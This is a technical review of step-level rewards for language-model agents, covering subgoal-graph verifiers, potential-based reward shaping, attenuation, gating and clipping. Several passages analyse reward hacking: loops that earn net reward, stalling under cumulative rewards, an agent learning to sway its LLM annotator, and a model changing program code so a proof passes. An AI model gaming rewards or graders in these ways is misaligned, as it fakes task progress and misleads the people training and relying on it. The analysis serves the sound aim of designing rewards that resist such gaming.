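The verifier in *Gaia2* (2026) compares only actions that change the environment, such as sending an email, with a reference list, so the agent can read and browse freely. The agent can pursue independent goals in any order, but an action must come after the actions it depends on. The tool names and the number of calls must also match the reference, so a route that reaches the same result through different changes would presumably fail. On 450 labeled attempts, the verifier's agreement with the labels was 0.98 and its precision was 0.99, meaning that nearly all the attempts it accepted were good.

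| Benchmark | Evidence | Order | Alternative routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard | State after each step | One sequence of subgoals per task | Detours between subgoals |
| CRAB | State after each action | A checkpoint counts only after its prerequisites | Any actions that reach the required states |
| ToolSandbox | Tool calls and databases at each turn | Any order that the graph allows | Any turns that match the milestones |
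| Gaia2 | Actions that change the environment | Free for independent goals, otherwise prerequisites first | Any amount of reading, but the same changes |

### Finding where a failure begins

When an attempt fails, a subgoal may be wrong because the agent made a mistake there or because it built on an earlier mistake. In *ArbiGraph*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates these two causes. They connected 18 mathematics or Python problems in a graph and recorded whether the agent got each one right.

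The agent must report its answers to the earlier problems before it receives the input for the next one. A tool returns the intended input if all the answers are correct, and otherwise returns another valid input that has a different answer. After an earlier mistake, the agent can therefore solve the new problem perfectly and still get the wrong result for that node. This prevents an error from being corrected by luck, as can happen when a program rounds a wrong answer to the right number and passes it to the next problem.

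Qwen3.8-27B solved 98.4% of the mathematics problems when given them one at a time. It finished a chain of 18 correctly in only 31.3% of attempts, compared with the 73.7% expected if its errors were independent. Averaged over three graph shapes and both subjects, the shortfall from the expected rate was 35.6 percentage points for Qwen, 45.0 for Gemma-4-31B-it and 11.0 for GPT-OSS-120B.

The records for individual nodes help explain the shortfall. When each task was listed after its prerequisites, 78–100% of failed attempts first went wrong on a problem for which the agent had received the right input, so most failures began with a wrong solution rather than a badly copied answer. When Golikov and colleagues shuffled the numbering so that some prerequisites came after the tasks that needed them, Gemma lost accuracy for another reason. In mathematics, 36% of its failures began at a problem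 whose input it had never requested, compared with 7% before the shuffle.

A model may, however, correctly solve problems that the task doesn't require. After Golikov and colleagues disconnected one branch from the final problem, GPT-OSS-120B still solved all seven of the problems they checked on that branch in 83.2% of attempts. Rewarding every correct node would encourage this unnecessary work, so a subgoal graph for training should contain only what the task requires. The researchers used the records for diagnosis and left their use as rewards to future work. The method also needs a known answer at every node, which is easier to arrange for generated problems than for ordinary office tasks.

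### Reading the environment's state

For training, the most direct evidence that a subgoal has been met is usually the state of the environment, such as a database record or the option selected on a page, rather than what the agent wrote about it.

*Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, gives an example from a simulated bank. A customer asks whether she qualifies for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent must verify her identity, check her transactions and tell her that she qualifies, without disturbing her pending application for another card. In one test attempt, the conversation was the same as in a correct attempt, but the database had no record of the identity check. One generated verifier accepted the conversation in place of the missing record. The verifier from Veritas required the record and rejected the attempt, as the benchmark's official verifier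 did. It still used the process to check conditions that left no trace in the database.

A program must also connect each condition to a step. Checking only the final database would show that a lotion has the wrong scent, but not which click selected it. One solution is to run the checks after every action and note which results change. Li and colleagues use VICT to link each condition to the actions that support it, including those that change the environment and those that reveal a fact about it. For example, selecting a size changes the page's state, while opening a product reveals an existing price.

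### Where a record came from

The current state may not be enough to show whether a subgoal has been met if the agent relies on something it saw many steps earlier. In ViStep-RL, for example, the agent has only its saved notes once an image is gone. A note can contain the right word by chance or attach it to the wrong image, so Chen and colleagues have the verifier check the text, the source image, and the reference to the tool call that produced the text.

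The verifier repeats its checks after every action. If the agent deletes or damages a note, the verifier marks the subgoal that the note supported as unmet, along with every subgoal that depends on it. The verifier also records what each action returned. If the agent searches its notes before saving anything, the search returns nothing, and saving the right note later doesn't make that search count, so the agent has to search again.

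To find out how much the agent relied on its notes, Chen and colleagues interfered with them on 200 new tasks. They used the smaller of their two trained agents, based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The strict check requires the right answer and valid evidence for every subgoal:

| Memory | Right answers (%) | Passed the strict check (%) | Successful tool calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 21.0 | 15.5 | 66.33 |
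| Stored notes corrupted | 3.5 | 0.0 | 60.47 |
| Writing notes disabled | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.32 |

With corrupted notes, 60.47% of tool calls still succeeded, nearly as many as before, but no episode passed the strict check. A call to retrieve a note can succeed even when the note is useless, so a reward for successful tool calls would have reflected almost none of the damage.

The drop in right answers is better evidence that the agent needed its notes than the zero in the strict column. The zero is less surprising because the verifier rejects corrupted notes by design, whereas the scoring of answers didn't depend on the notes. The agent still answered seven tasks correctly with corrupted notes, but the strict check rejected all seven because the evidence behind them was no longer valid.

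One task shows how marking subgoals helps locate a failure. Three versions of the larger agent read the words "JAG," "owed" and "think" in three images and saved all of them correctly. They then had to name the image that contained "think" without seeing the images again. The untrained version searched its notes for the wrong kind of label and found nothing in 11 tries. A version trained only to imitate examples retrieved the note about "JAG" and wrongly named the first image. The version trained with ViStep-RL retrieved all three notes and answered correctly. The verifier marked six of the eight subgoals as met for each of the first two versions and all eight for the last, so the failures came from retrieving the notes, not from reading the images.

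Chen and colleagues also asked three people to judge the notes from 200 tasks without knowing which agent had written them. In 68.0% of the ViStep-RL agent's attempts, at least two of the three judged that every note named its correct source, compared with 63.5% for the imitation-trained agent and 62.5% for an agent trained by GRPO on final answers. The improvement is modest, and about a third of the ViStep-RL agent's attempts still failed this test.

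### Met, broken and repaired

Many agent tasks have no program that can check every subgoal, so in DARS Chen and colleagues rely on the annotator. It sees what the agent observed and did at each step and how the environment responded. It also sees whether the attempt succeeded and, for search and mathematics questions, the correct answer. It marks which subgoals each step verified, broke or repaired, but it never assigns a score. A program applies fixed rules to the marks to keep track of each subgoal's status:

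| Marks on a subgoal at one step | Status afterward |
|---|---|
| Verified | Met, unless it was already broken |
| Broken | Broken |
| Repaired | Not yet met |
| Repaired and verified | Met |
| None | Unchanged |

Repairing a mistake doesn't by itself meet a subgoal. Suppose the agent needs a lotion but has opened a body wash. Closing the page removes the wrong product, but the product-type subgoal is met only when the agent opens a lotion. The agent often does both in one step, and under the instructions for shopping tasks, a repair counts when the agent reaches a product of the right type.

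Chen and colleagues tested how much this distinction mattered by replaying recorded marks under a looser rule that accepted either a repair or a verification. The rewards were unchanged in 88.7% of household attempts and 97.6% of shopping attempts, so the stricter rule, though easy to justify, has little effect on most of the training data.

The evidence for a subgoal also remains when one of its prerequisites is no longer met. If the product type becomes wrong after the agent has selected a size, the size still counts, because the click that selected it is separate evidence. It counts for less, by an amount that the next section explains. If the shop keeps the size selected, the size regains its full value as soon as the agent gets the type right again.

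If the shop clears the selected size when the agent leaves the page, the annotator must mark the size subgoal as broken too, and the agent has to select the size again. Without separate marks for the two subgoals, a program could not determine whether returning to the lotion was enough.

### A lotion purchase, step by step

Suppose the agent must buy an 8-ounce lavender body lotion for no more than $15. The table applies the DARS instructions for WebShop to one possible attempt. The last four columns give the status of each subgoal after each step, and a dash means the agent has neither met nor broken that subgoal.

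| Step | Action | Marks | Type | Size | Scent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for body lotion | None | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Opens a $12 lotion | Type and price verified | met | – | – | met |
| 3 | Selects 8 ounces | Size verified | met | met | – | met |
| 4 | Selects vanilla | Scent broken | met | met | broken | met |
| 5 | Selects lavender | Scent repaired and verified | met | met | met | met |
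| 6 | Returns to the results without buying | Size and scent broken | met | broken | broken | met |
| 7 | Opens a $9 body wash | Type broken | broken | broken | broken | met |
| 8 | Returns to the results | None | broken | broken | broken | met |
| 9 | Reopens the lotion | Type repaired and verified | met | broken | broken | met |
| 10 | Selects 8 ounces | Size repaired and verified | met | met | broken | met |
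| 11 | Selects lavender | Scent repaired and verified | met | met | met | met |
| 12 | Buys the lotion | None | met | met | met | met |

The purchase is correct, so a check of the final result would find nothing wrong. The marks show that the agent had everything it needed at step 5, then spent the next six steps losing and recovering its progress.

At step 6 the agent loses its selections but keeps the product type, because the instructions let type and price remain met while the agent browses similar products. The body wash is the wrong type, so the type subgoal is then no longer met. The price subgoal still is, because the body wash costs less than $15. Step 8 gets no mark, because the agent has left the wrong product but still isn't viewing a lotion.

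In Chen and colleagues' illustration of DARS, the size and scent selections are kept after the detour. If they were kept here too, steps 6 and 7 would undo only the type subgoal, and all four subgoals would be met again at step 9. The difference comes from how the shop stores selections, so whoever writes the annotator's instructions needs to know how the environment behaves.

The purchase at step 12 adds no mark because it only makes the existing selections permanent.

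A program could check many of these subgoals by reading the selected options and the price from the page. Vaguer requirements need more judgment, for example to decide whether a product listed as a "body milk" counts as a lotion.

### How reliable the annotator is

In one test of the DARS annotator, Chen and colleagues had the same model mark the same 1,000 failed household attempts twice. They measured agreement between the two sets of marks with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.84 for verifications, 0.68 for breaks and 0.59 for repairs. The annotator was least consistent about repairs, which are also the rarest marks.

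They then trained a smaller annotator, Qwen3-8B, on 23,498 annotations by the original annotator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Step credits computed from the two models' marks had a correlation of 0.81, close to the 0.86 between credits computed from two sets of marks by the original model. In a matched pair of training runs, the household agent reached a peak success rate of 92.2% with the smaller annotator and 89.1% with the original, a difference within the noise of the evaluation.

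All three sets of marks could match perfectly and still be wrong. If the original annotator always marks an object as picked up when the agent has only seen it, it will make that mistake on both readings, and a model trained to copy it will learn the same mistake. The training result shows that the small annotator is good enough to replace the large one on these tasks, but not that either marks the steps correctly.

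Checking annotations against the attempts themselves is more informative. Six reviewers did this for 54 annotations from a live training run and found 34 correct (63%), 12 with a minor error (22%) and 8 with a major one (15%). A typical minor error was marking a verification one step too early or too late. The major errors included giving credit for seeing an object but not for picking it up later, and giving too much credit to a failed attempt. In about 15 cases the agent had handled the wrong object, and the reviewers found that the annotations gave it no credit for doing so. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, including six whose output the program couldn't read, so 15% is not an estimate of the overall rate of major errors.

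The annotator's marks also distinguished successful attempts from failed ones well. When Chen and colleagues compared one of each, the successful attempt had the higher final graph score about 93% of the time. But the annotator had access to the attempts' outcomes, which could have influenced its marks. The result also provides little evidence of whether the marks for intermediate steps were accurate.

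Some errors came from how the researchers presented the attempt to the annotator. In an early format, an action's result appeared only as the observation at the start of the next step, so the annotator often marked that step and credited the wrong action. With the larger household agent, 39.6% of the credited marks were one step late. Attaching each result to the action that produced it reduced this to 0.7%. In search tasks, the same change raised the share of facts credited to the query that found them from 0% to 54%, and the rest were still credited to another step.

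It would be worth comparing a random sample of marks with the environment's records where they exist. A household simulator, for example, records whether the agent is holding the potato. Reviewers could then concentrate on the conditions that no program can check. They would need to repeat the comparison during training, because the agent's behavior changes and it may learn to write in ways that sway the annotator's marks, a problem discussed in a later section.

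### What the annotation costs

DARS calls the annotator once for each attempt it marks, regardless of how many steps the attempt has. For the smaller household agent, Chen and colleagues annotated only failed attempts, so the number of calls per update fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent improved. An update took 340–420 seconds with DARS and 270–400 seconds with GiGPO alone. The agent's text generation took up about three-quarters of the time.

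Replacing the large annotator with the small one barely reduced the time per update, from 512 seconds to 506. It also removed the dependence on an outside service, which can matter more. In some early household runs, failed calls left 5–12% of attempts without annotations, and the agent received only the environment's usual reward for those attempts. Later runs had almost no missing annotations because they used longer time limits and allowed the annotator longer outputs.

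## Turning subgoal progress into step rewards

Training requires turning the list of subgoals that the agent met, broke or repaired into a number for each step. DARS and ViStep-RL both assign each state of the graph a potential, which measures how much valid progress that state represents, and reward each step according to how much it changes the potential.

### The potential and its changes

Let $z_{t,i}$ be 1 if subgoal $i$ counts as met after step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that subgoal. The potential after step $t$ is the weighted share of subgoals met, and the incremental reward is its change:

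$$\Phi_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, z_{t,i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

The potential ranges from 0 to 1. The four subgoals in the lotion graph have equal weight, so meeting one adds 0.25. The table applies the formula to the twelve-step purchase described earlier, in which the agent had everything right at step 5 but left to look at a body wash before buying.

| Step | Action | Potential | Incremental reward |
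|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for body lotion | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens a $12 lotion | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 3 | Selects 8 ounces | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 | Selects vanilla | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | Selects lavender | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| 6 | Returns to the results without buying | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | Opens a $9 body wash | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Returns to the results | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 | Reopens the lotion | 0.50 | +0.25 |
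| 10 | Selects 8 ounces | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | Selects lavender | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| 12 | Buys the lotion | 1.00 | 0 |

Selecting vanilla at step 4 earns 0 rather than a penalty, because the agent had no credit for the scent subgoal to lose. Switching from lavender to vanilla would have earned −0.25. ViStep-RL also subtracts a fixed penalty for certain errors, such as a failed tool call or an unsupported answer. The penalty is one divided by the number of subgoals, which is the average value of a subgoal.

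Without such charges, the rewards over a whole attempt add up to something simple. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \dots + (\Phi_T - \Phi_{T-1}) = \Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

The potential starts at 0, so the total equals the final potential, which is 1 in the lotion purchase. An agent that opened the lotion, chose the size and scent, and bought it in five steps would also get 1, so losing and recovering the selections doesn't change the total. The individual steps still get different rewards, such as −0.50 for leaving the lotion and −0.25 for opening the body wash, which a step-level training method can use.

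### Why not pay for the whole potential?

A cumulative reward gives the agent the whole potential at every step, so its total is the sum of the "Potential" column. A subgoal met at step $t_i$ and kept until step $T$ is rewarded $T - t_i + 1$ times. The twelve-step purchase earns 7.25, while the direct five-step purchase earns 3.25. An agent that selected the right size and scent by step 4 and then stayed on the page until a 30-step limit would earn 28.25 without buying anything.

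Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for ViStep-RL. Let $\alpha$ be the answer's share of the total weight. An agent that immediately meets every subgoal except the answer and then stalls for $T$ steps collects $T(1-\alpha)$. An agent that progresses steadily and finishes at step $T$ collects $(T+1)/2$. With eight equal subgoals and a limit of 32 actions, the stalling agent collects 28 and the finishing agent collects 16.5. Under the incremental reward, they collect 0.875 and 1, respectively.

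They also show that no other kind of formula would do. Suppose the reward for a step is some function $F(\varphi, \psi)$ of the potential before it, $\varphi$, and after it, $\psi$, and that any sequence of steps returning to its starting potential must earn zero in total. Define $h(x) = F(0, x)$. Going from 0 to $x$ and back must earn zero, so $F(x, 0) = -h(x)$. Going from 0 to $\varphi$, then to $\psi$ and back to 0 must also earn zero, which gives

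$$F(\varphi, \psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$$

So a reward of this type rules out loops with positive total reward only if it is the change in some function $h$ of the potential. For the incremental reward, $h(x) = x$.

Differences also limit the damage when a checker repeats a mistake throughout an attempt. If a program wrongly marks the size as met from step 3 to step 30, the incremental total is 0.25 too high, compared with 7 for the cumulative total. If the program corrects itself halfway, the incremental total is right again, although one step was wrongly given 0.25 and a later step was wrongly penalized by the same amount.

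### The shaping theorem

Extra rewards meant to guide an agent caused problems long before language models. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

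Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a short row of positions in which every move has a reward of −1. If moves toward the goal also earn a bonus of 3, an agent that steps forward and then back gains a net reward of 1, so it can keep increasing its total by repeating the loop. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, the forward step still earns a bonus of 3, but the backward step loses 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without a bonus.

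Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such guidance is safe. They considered a shaping reward $F$ that is added to the task's own reward and has the form

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Their theorem is that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds whatever potential the designer chooses, even a bad one. They also proved a converse: for any shaping reward that depends on a transition but lacks this form, there are tasks in which it leads the agent to a worse policy.

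The proof compares the value of actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines $Q^*$ and rearranging turns it into the same equation for the shaped task, with

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The shift depends on the state, not the action, so the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount and the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for any policy, not just the optimal one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

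Subgoals were part of this work from the start. In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was $-\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$, where $n$ is the number of subgoals completed and $t$ is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag therefore raised the potential by a fifth of $t$, which is close to counting the share of subgoals met.

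The identity also implies that the ideal potential $\Phi(s)$ would equal the true value of every state, since an agent could then tell from the immediate reward alone whether an action was the best available. AgentPRM tries to learn that value, which it calls the "promise" of a step. A subgoal count is a much cruder substitute, since an agent that has met three of the four lotion subgoals does not have a 75% chance of success.

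### Where subgoal rewards depart from the theorem

The theorem has conditions, and reward methods for language-model agents meet only some of them.

The original theorem assumes that the potential is a fixed function of the current state, but a subgoal's status may depend on what the agent did many steps ago. This is a fairly minor problem, because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the result to potentials that depend on the history of visited states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the theory, explains that even a potential that changes during training can be safe if each step uses the potential as it was when the agent left one state and as it was when the agent reached the next. However, the potential must not use information that was unavailable when the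 agent acted. The DARS annotator may break this rule, because it marks the steps only after reading the whole attempt.

The shaping reward must use the same $\gamma$ that the training method applies to later rewards. DARS takes plain differences, which may then be discounted by GiGPO, the training method it was combined with for shopping and household tasks. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a subgoal worth 0.25 that is met now and lost nine steps later still adds 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.95⁹ = 0.09 to the discounted return from the first step, although the agent has kept none of that progress. The theorem's formula avoids this by giving a small negative reward for each step on which progress is held but doesn't change. At a potential of 0.75, that reward is 0.95 × 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.04.

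**A final potential of zero.** This is the important one. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an attempt that ends after $N$ steps:

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

$U$ is the original total and $U_\Phi$ is the shaped one. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the agent ends up. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping changes their totals to $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the ending with no reward earns the agent more whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every attempt fixes this.

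For an agent that bought the right lotion in the wrong scent, that would mean a final reward of −0.75, which cancels its earlier rewards. Every failed attempt would then total zero, so a group with no successes would again give GRPO no learning signal. Individual steps would still have different rewards, but the graph would lose much of its purpose.

Researchers who want to reward partial progress therefore keep the final potential. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) keeps it for failed attempts as partial credit. *Tev* (2026), which applies potential differences to long agent tasks, explicitly rejects the theorem's guarantee because the reward is meant to depend on partial progress. It keeps a weaker property, that any successful attempt scores higher than any failed one.

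ViStep-RL has a similar property. An attempt gets a total of 1 only if it meets every subgoal without an error, and an attempt that fails gets at most $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is again the answer's share of the weight. From this Chen and colleagues derive a minimum success rate for any policy with an average total of $\bar{R}$:

$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \bar{R}}{\alpha}$$

With eight equal subgoals, average progress of 0.95 means that at least 60% of attempts succeed. At 0.875, it's possible that none do, because an agent could reach that average by completing seven subgoals in every attempt and never giving the answer.

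A reward that ranks every success above every failure can still change which policy is best, because an agent usually has to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose one way of shopping meets all four lotion subgoals half the time and none otherwise, while another always meets three but never the fourth. The first averages an incremental reward of 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the method that never succeeds earns more. A large enough separate reward for the final result reverses the order, and the next section covers how to add one.

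A method that meets every condition is still not guaranteed to learn faster, because the theorem only concerns which policy is best, and even a useless potential satisfies it. Bahrpeyma also reports an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well a neural network learned, although in theory it should make no difference.

### When a prerequisite breaks

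The potential so far counts each subgoal separately. Suppose the agent has met all four lotion subgoals and then opens a body wash, in a shop that keeps the selected size and scent. The product type is now wrong, and the designer has to decide how much the size and scent should still add to the potential.

The simplest choice is to leave them alone. Only the product type loses its credit, and the potential falls from 1 to 0.75.

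DARS attenuates them. Chen and colleagues give each subgoal a factor that depends on its distance from the nearest broken ancestor, counted in arrows:

$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_{t,i}\,e^{-\lambda d_{t,i}}$$

$M$ is the number of subgoals, $S_{t,i}$ is 1 if subgoal $i$ has been met on its own evidence, and $d_{t,i}$ is the subgoal's distance, in arrows, below a broken ancestor. A subgoal with no broken ancestor keeps its full value. The constant $\lambda$ sets how steeply credit falls with distance. With $\lambda = 1$, a subgoal one arrow below the break keeps $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its value, and a subgoal two arrows below keeps 14%. In the lotion graph, price keeps its full value, while size and scent keep 37% each, so the potential falls to (1 + 0.368 + 0.368) / 4 = 0.434.

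ViStep-RL gates them. A subgoal counts only if its own evidence and the evidence for every one of its ancestors hold, which the formula expresses as a product:

$$z_{t,i} = b_{t,i}\prod_{j \in \text{Anc}(i)} b_{t,j}$$

Here $b_{t,i}$ is 1 if the evidence for subgoal $i$ itself holds, and $\text{Anc}(i)$ is the set of its ancestors. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the agent loses credit for the broken subgoal and every subgoal that depends on it. In the example, size and scent lose all their credit, only price remains, and the potential falls to 0.25. ViStep-RL makes one exception during training, for subgoals that require the agent to retrieve saved notes. An agent that finds two of three required notes gets two-thirds of the credit, even before the evidence behind them is complete.

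The treatments also differ in what they require for recovery:

| State of the lotion purchase | No treatment | Attenuation, λ = 1 | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four subgoals met | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product type broken | 0.75 | 0.434 | 0.25 |
| Product type repaired but not yet met | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Product type met again | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In DARS, a prerequisite reduces the value of later work only if it is broken, not if the agent hasn't met it yet. Closing the body wash therefore restores the size and scent to full value even before the agent has found a lotion. Under gating, they stay at zero until the agent finds one.

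The potential depends on the graph's arrows as well as the formula. If price also depended on product type, as the earlier discussion of the graph suggested it might, three subgoals would each keep 37% of their credit under attenuation, and the potential would fall to 0.276. If the four subgoals formed a chain from type to size to scent to price, the last three would keep 37%, 14% and 5%, and the potential would fall to 0.138. The credit for price would drop from 0.25 to 0.012 only because it comes last in the chain. Gating would reduce the potential to 0 for both graphs.

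### Which steps get the credit

Suppose instead that the agent starts with a $9 body wash, selects the right size and scent there, and then switches to a lotion within the price limit. If the shop keeps the selections, the three treatments give these rewards:

| Step | No treatment | Attenuation, λ = 1 | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the body wash | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Selects 8 ounces | +0.25 | +0.092 | 0 |
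| Selects lavender | +0.25 | +0.092 | 0 |
| Opens the lotion | +0.25 | +0.566 | +0.75 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are the same because the attempt ends in the same state. Gating puts three-quarters of the credit on the click that opened the lotion. This is partly reasonable, since the selections were worth nothing to the user until then. But the agent gets 0 for choosing a size whether the size is right or wrong, so if it never finds a lotion, it learns nothing about sizes from that attempt.

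With no treatment, the agent learns about sizes but has less reason to fix the product. It ends with 0.75 if it buys the body wash, but only 0.5 if it buys a lotion at the right price in the wrong size and scent, although the lotion is arguably nearer to what the user asked for. Attenuation lowers the body wash's reward to $(1 + 2e^{-\lambda})/4$, which is below the lotion's 0.5 only if $\lambda$ is above ln 2, or about 0.69. For example, the body wash gets 0.434 at $\lambda = 1$ but 0.553 at $\lambda = 0.5$, which still ranks it above the lotion.

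A designer can therefore choose $\lambda$ without trying several values, by writing down a few pairs of failed attempts, deciding which attempt in each pair is better, and checking that the potential ranks them the same way. This will not always be enough to choose $\lambda$. In the DARS training runs, which a later section examines, a value of 0.5 did slightly better than 1.

The checker's reliability matters too. If an annotator wrongly marks the product type as broken when all four subgoals hold, the error lowers the score by 0.25 with no treatment, 0.566 with attenuation and 0.75 with gating. A gate is easier to justify in ViStep-RL, where a program checks recorded evidence, than it would be in DARS, where a language model reads a transcript.

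### A second mistake that raises the score

The DARS formula uses only a subgoal's nearest broken ancestor, and the subgoal keeps more credit the closer it is to that break. Chen and colleagues point out the odd consequence that a new break, closer to the subgoal than the existing one, increases the subgoal's credit.

Suppose a request names a shop, product type depends on the shop, and size and scent depend on product type. The agent has met all four subgoals and then moves to the wrong shop. The shop subgoal drops to zero. Product type is one arrow below it and keeps 37% of its value, while size and scent are two arrows below and keep 14% each, so the potential is (0.368 + 0.135 + 0.135) / 4 = 0.160. If the agent then also switches to the wrong type of product, product type drops to zero, but size and scent rise to 37% each because they are now only one arrow below the nearest unmet subgoal.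 The potential rises to 0.184, so the agent gets a reward of 0.024 for its second mistake.

The effect is small in this example, and it requires a graph at least three levels deep, so it can't happen in the ordinary lotion graph. Multiplying the factors for all broken ancestors would remove the effect, because another break could then only lower a subgoal's value. GEAR does much the same with the links between its criteria.

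### Clipping the changes

DARS makes one more adjustment. It limits how much reward a single step can bring or cost:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \rho\,\text{clip}(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1},\, -\kappa,\, \kappa)$$

The clip function replaces any change larger than $\kappa$ with $\kappa$ and any change below $-\kappa$ with $-\kappa$. The constant $\rho$ sets the overall scale and is 1 in the calculations below. The DARS experiments used $\kappa = 0.3$, except for some runs with a small model on WebShop, which used $\kappa = 1$ and so had no effective limit. A cap presumably keeps one large change from dominating an update, but it also means that gains and losses around a loop no longer always cancel, so a loop can earn a net reward.

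Take the full lotion graph with $\lambda = 1$. The agent breaks the product type, repairs it in one step and meets it again in another:

| Step | Potential after the step | Change | Clipped at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the product type | 0.434 | −0.566 | −0.30 |
| Repairs it | 0.750 | +0.316 | +0.30 |
| Meets it again | 1 | +0.250 | +0.25 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.25 |

The agent is back where it started but has gained a net reward of 0.25, as much as it would get for meeting a new subgoal. The cap reduced the penalty by 0.266 and the later rewards by only 0.016. If the agent repaired the product type and met it again in the same step, as often happens on WebShop, the reward would be capped at +0.3 and the net gain would disappear.

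But the twelve-step purchase at the start of this section shows that the agent can profit there as well. Leaving the lotion at step 6 broke two subgoals at once, so the penalty should have been 0.50. The cap reduces it to 0.30, and the agent then recovers its progress in steps of 0.25, which are too small to be capped. Steps 6 to 11 therefore earn 0.20 instead of 0. The cap also reduces the reward for opening the lotion at step 2 from 0.50 to 0.30. In this example the cap rewards the detour, since the whole attempt earns 1.00 while the direct five-step purchase, which has the same capped step but no detour, earns 0.80.

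All this follows from the published formulas; no one observed an agent learning to do it. Whether an agent would learn it depends on the rest of the training method, including the reward for the final result. Chen and colleagues say that clipping, discounting and comparisons within groups can all disrupt the cancellation, and they don't claim policy invariance for their reward. The ViStep-RL theorem about loops leads to the same conclusion. A clipped difference is no longer a difference of any function, so some loop must have a total reward other than zero. Since clipping treats gains and losses alike, a loop that loses reward in one direction gains it in the other, if the environment lets the agent go that way.

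Multiplying every change in potential by the same small number would limit large rewards without this side effect, because the scaled changes still add up to the scaled final potential. DARS already has such a number, $\rho$, but scaling also reduces the rewards for ordinary steps.

A clipped reward can be safe for other reasons. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) trained robots with a step reward based on how much more often an action in a given state occurred in successful attempts than in failed ones. They clip the logarithm of that ratio and add it to the outcome reward. They prove that any policy that maximizes the sum also maximizes the outcome reward. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so an agent that once succeeded from some point can do so again. It doesn't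 cover potential differences on a subgoal graph, so it doesn't show that the cap in DARS is safe.

### Rewarding the order itself

In all of these methods, the order of the steps matters only through its effect on the potential. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, reward order directly. Their system, TopoVerus, repairs proofs that a program written in Rust meets its specification. Much of such a proof consists of loop invariants, statements that stay true each time the program goes around a loop. In a binary search, for example, one invariant might be that the search range stays inside the list, and another that everything to the left of the range is smaller than the target.

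The method finds the arrows between invariants automatically. For each training problem, it starts from a correct proof and tests which sets of the proof's invariants are self-supporting, meaning that they are all true when the loop begins and one pass through the loop preserves them all. Invariant A is a prerequisite of invariant B if every self-supporting set that contains B also contains A. Unlike a subgoal graph, the resulting graph can contain cycles, because two invariants can be prerequisites of each other. The method merges such invariants into one group and ignores their order within it.

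The reward for a repaired proof is then

$$R_{\text{dep}} = \frac{|V'|}{|V|} \times \frac{\text{arrows in the right order}}{\text{arrows between invariants in } V'}$$

$V$ is the set of invariants in the correct proof, and $V'$ is the set of those the model also wrote, allowing for small differences in wording. An arrow is in the right order if the prerequisite comes earlier in the model's text, and arrows inside a merged group don't count. If the correct proof has five invariants, and the model writes four of them with three of the four arrows between them in the right order, it gets 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6. If there are no arrows to count, the second factor is 1.

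The dependency reward is added to the main reward, which the model gets when the verifier accepts the proof. The entire reward is zero if the model changes the program's executable code, which would be an easy way to make a proof go through. The trained model repaired 61.6% of 471 problems on the first try, 5.7 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.9 points more than a version trained without the dependency reward. That version lacked both factors of the dependency reward, so some or all of the gain may come from rewarding the right invariants rather than their order.

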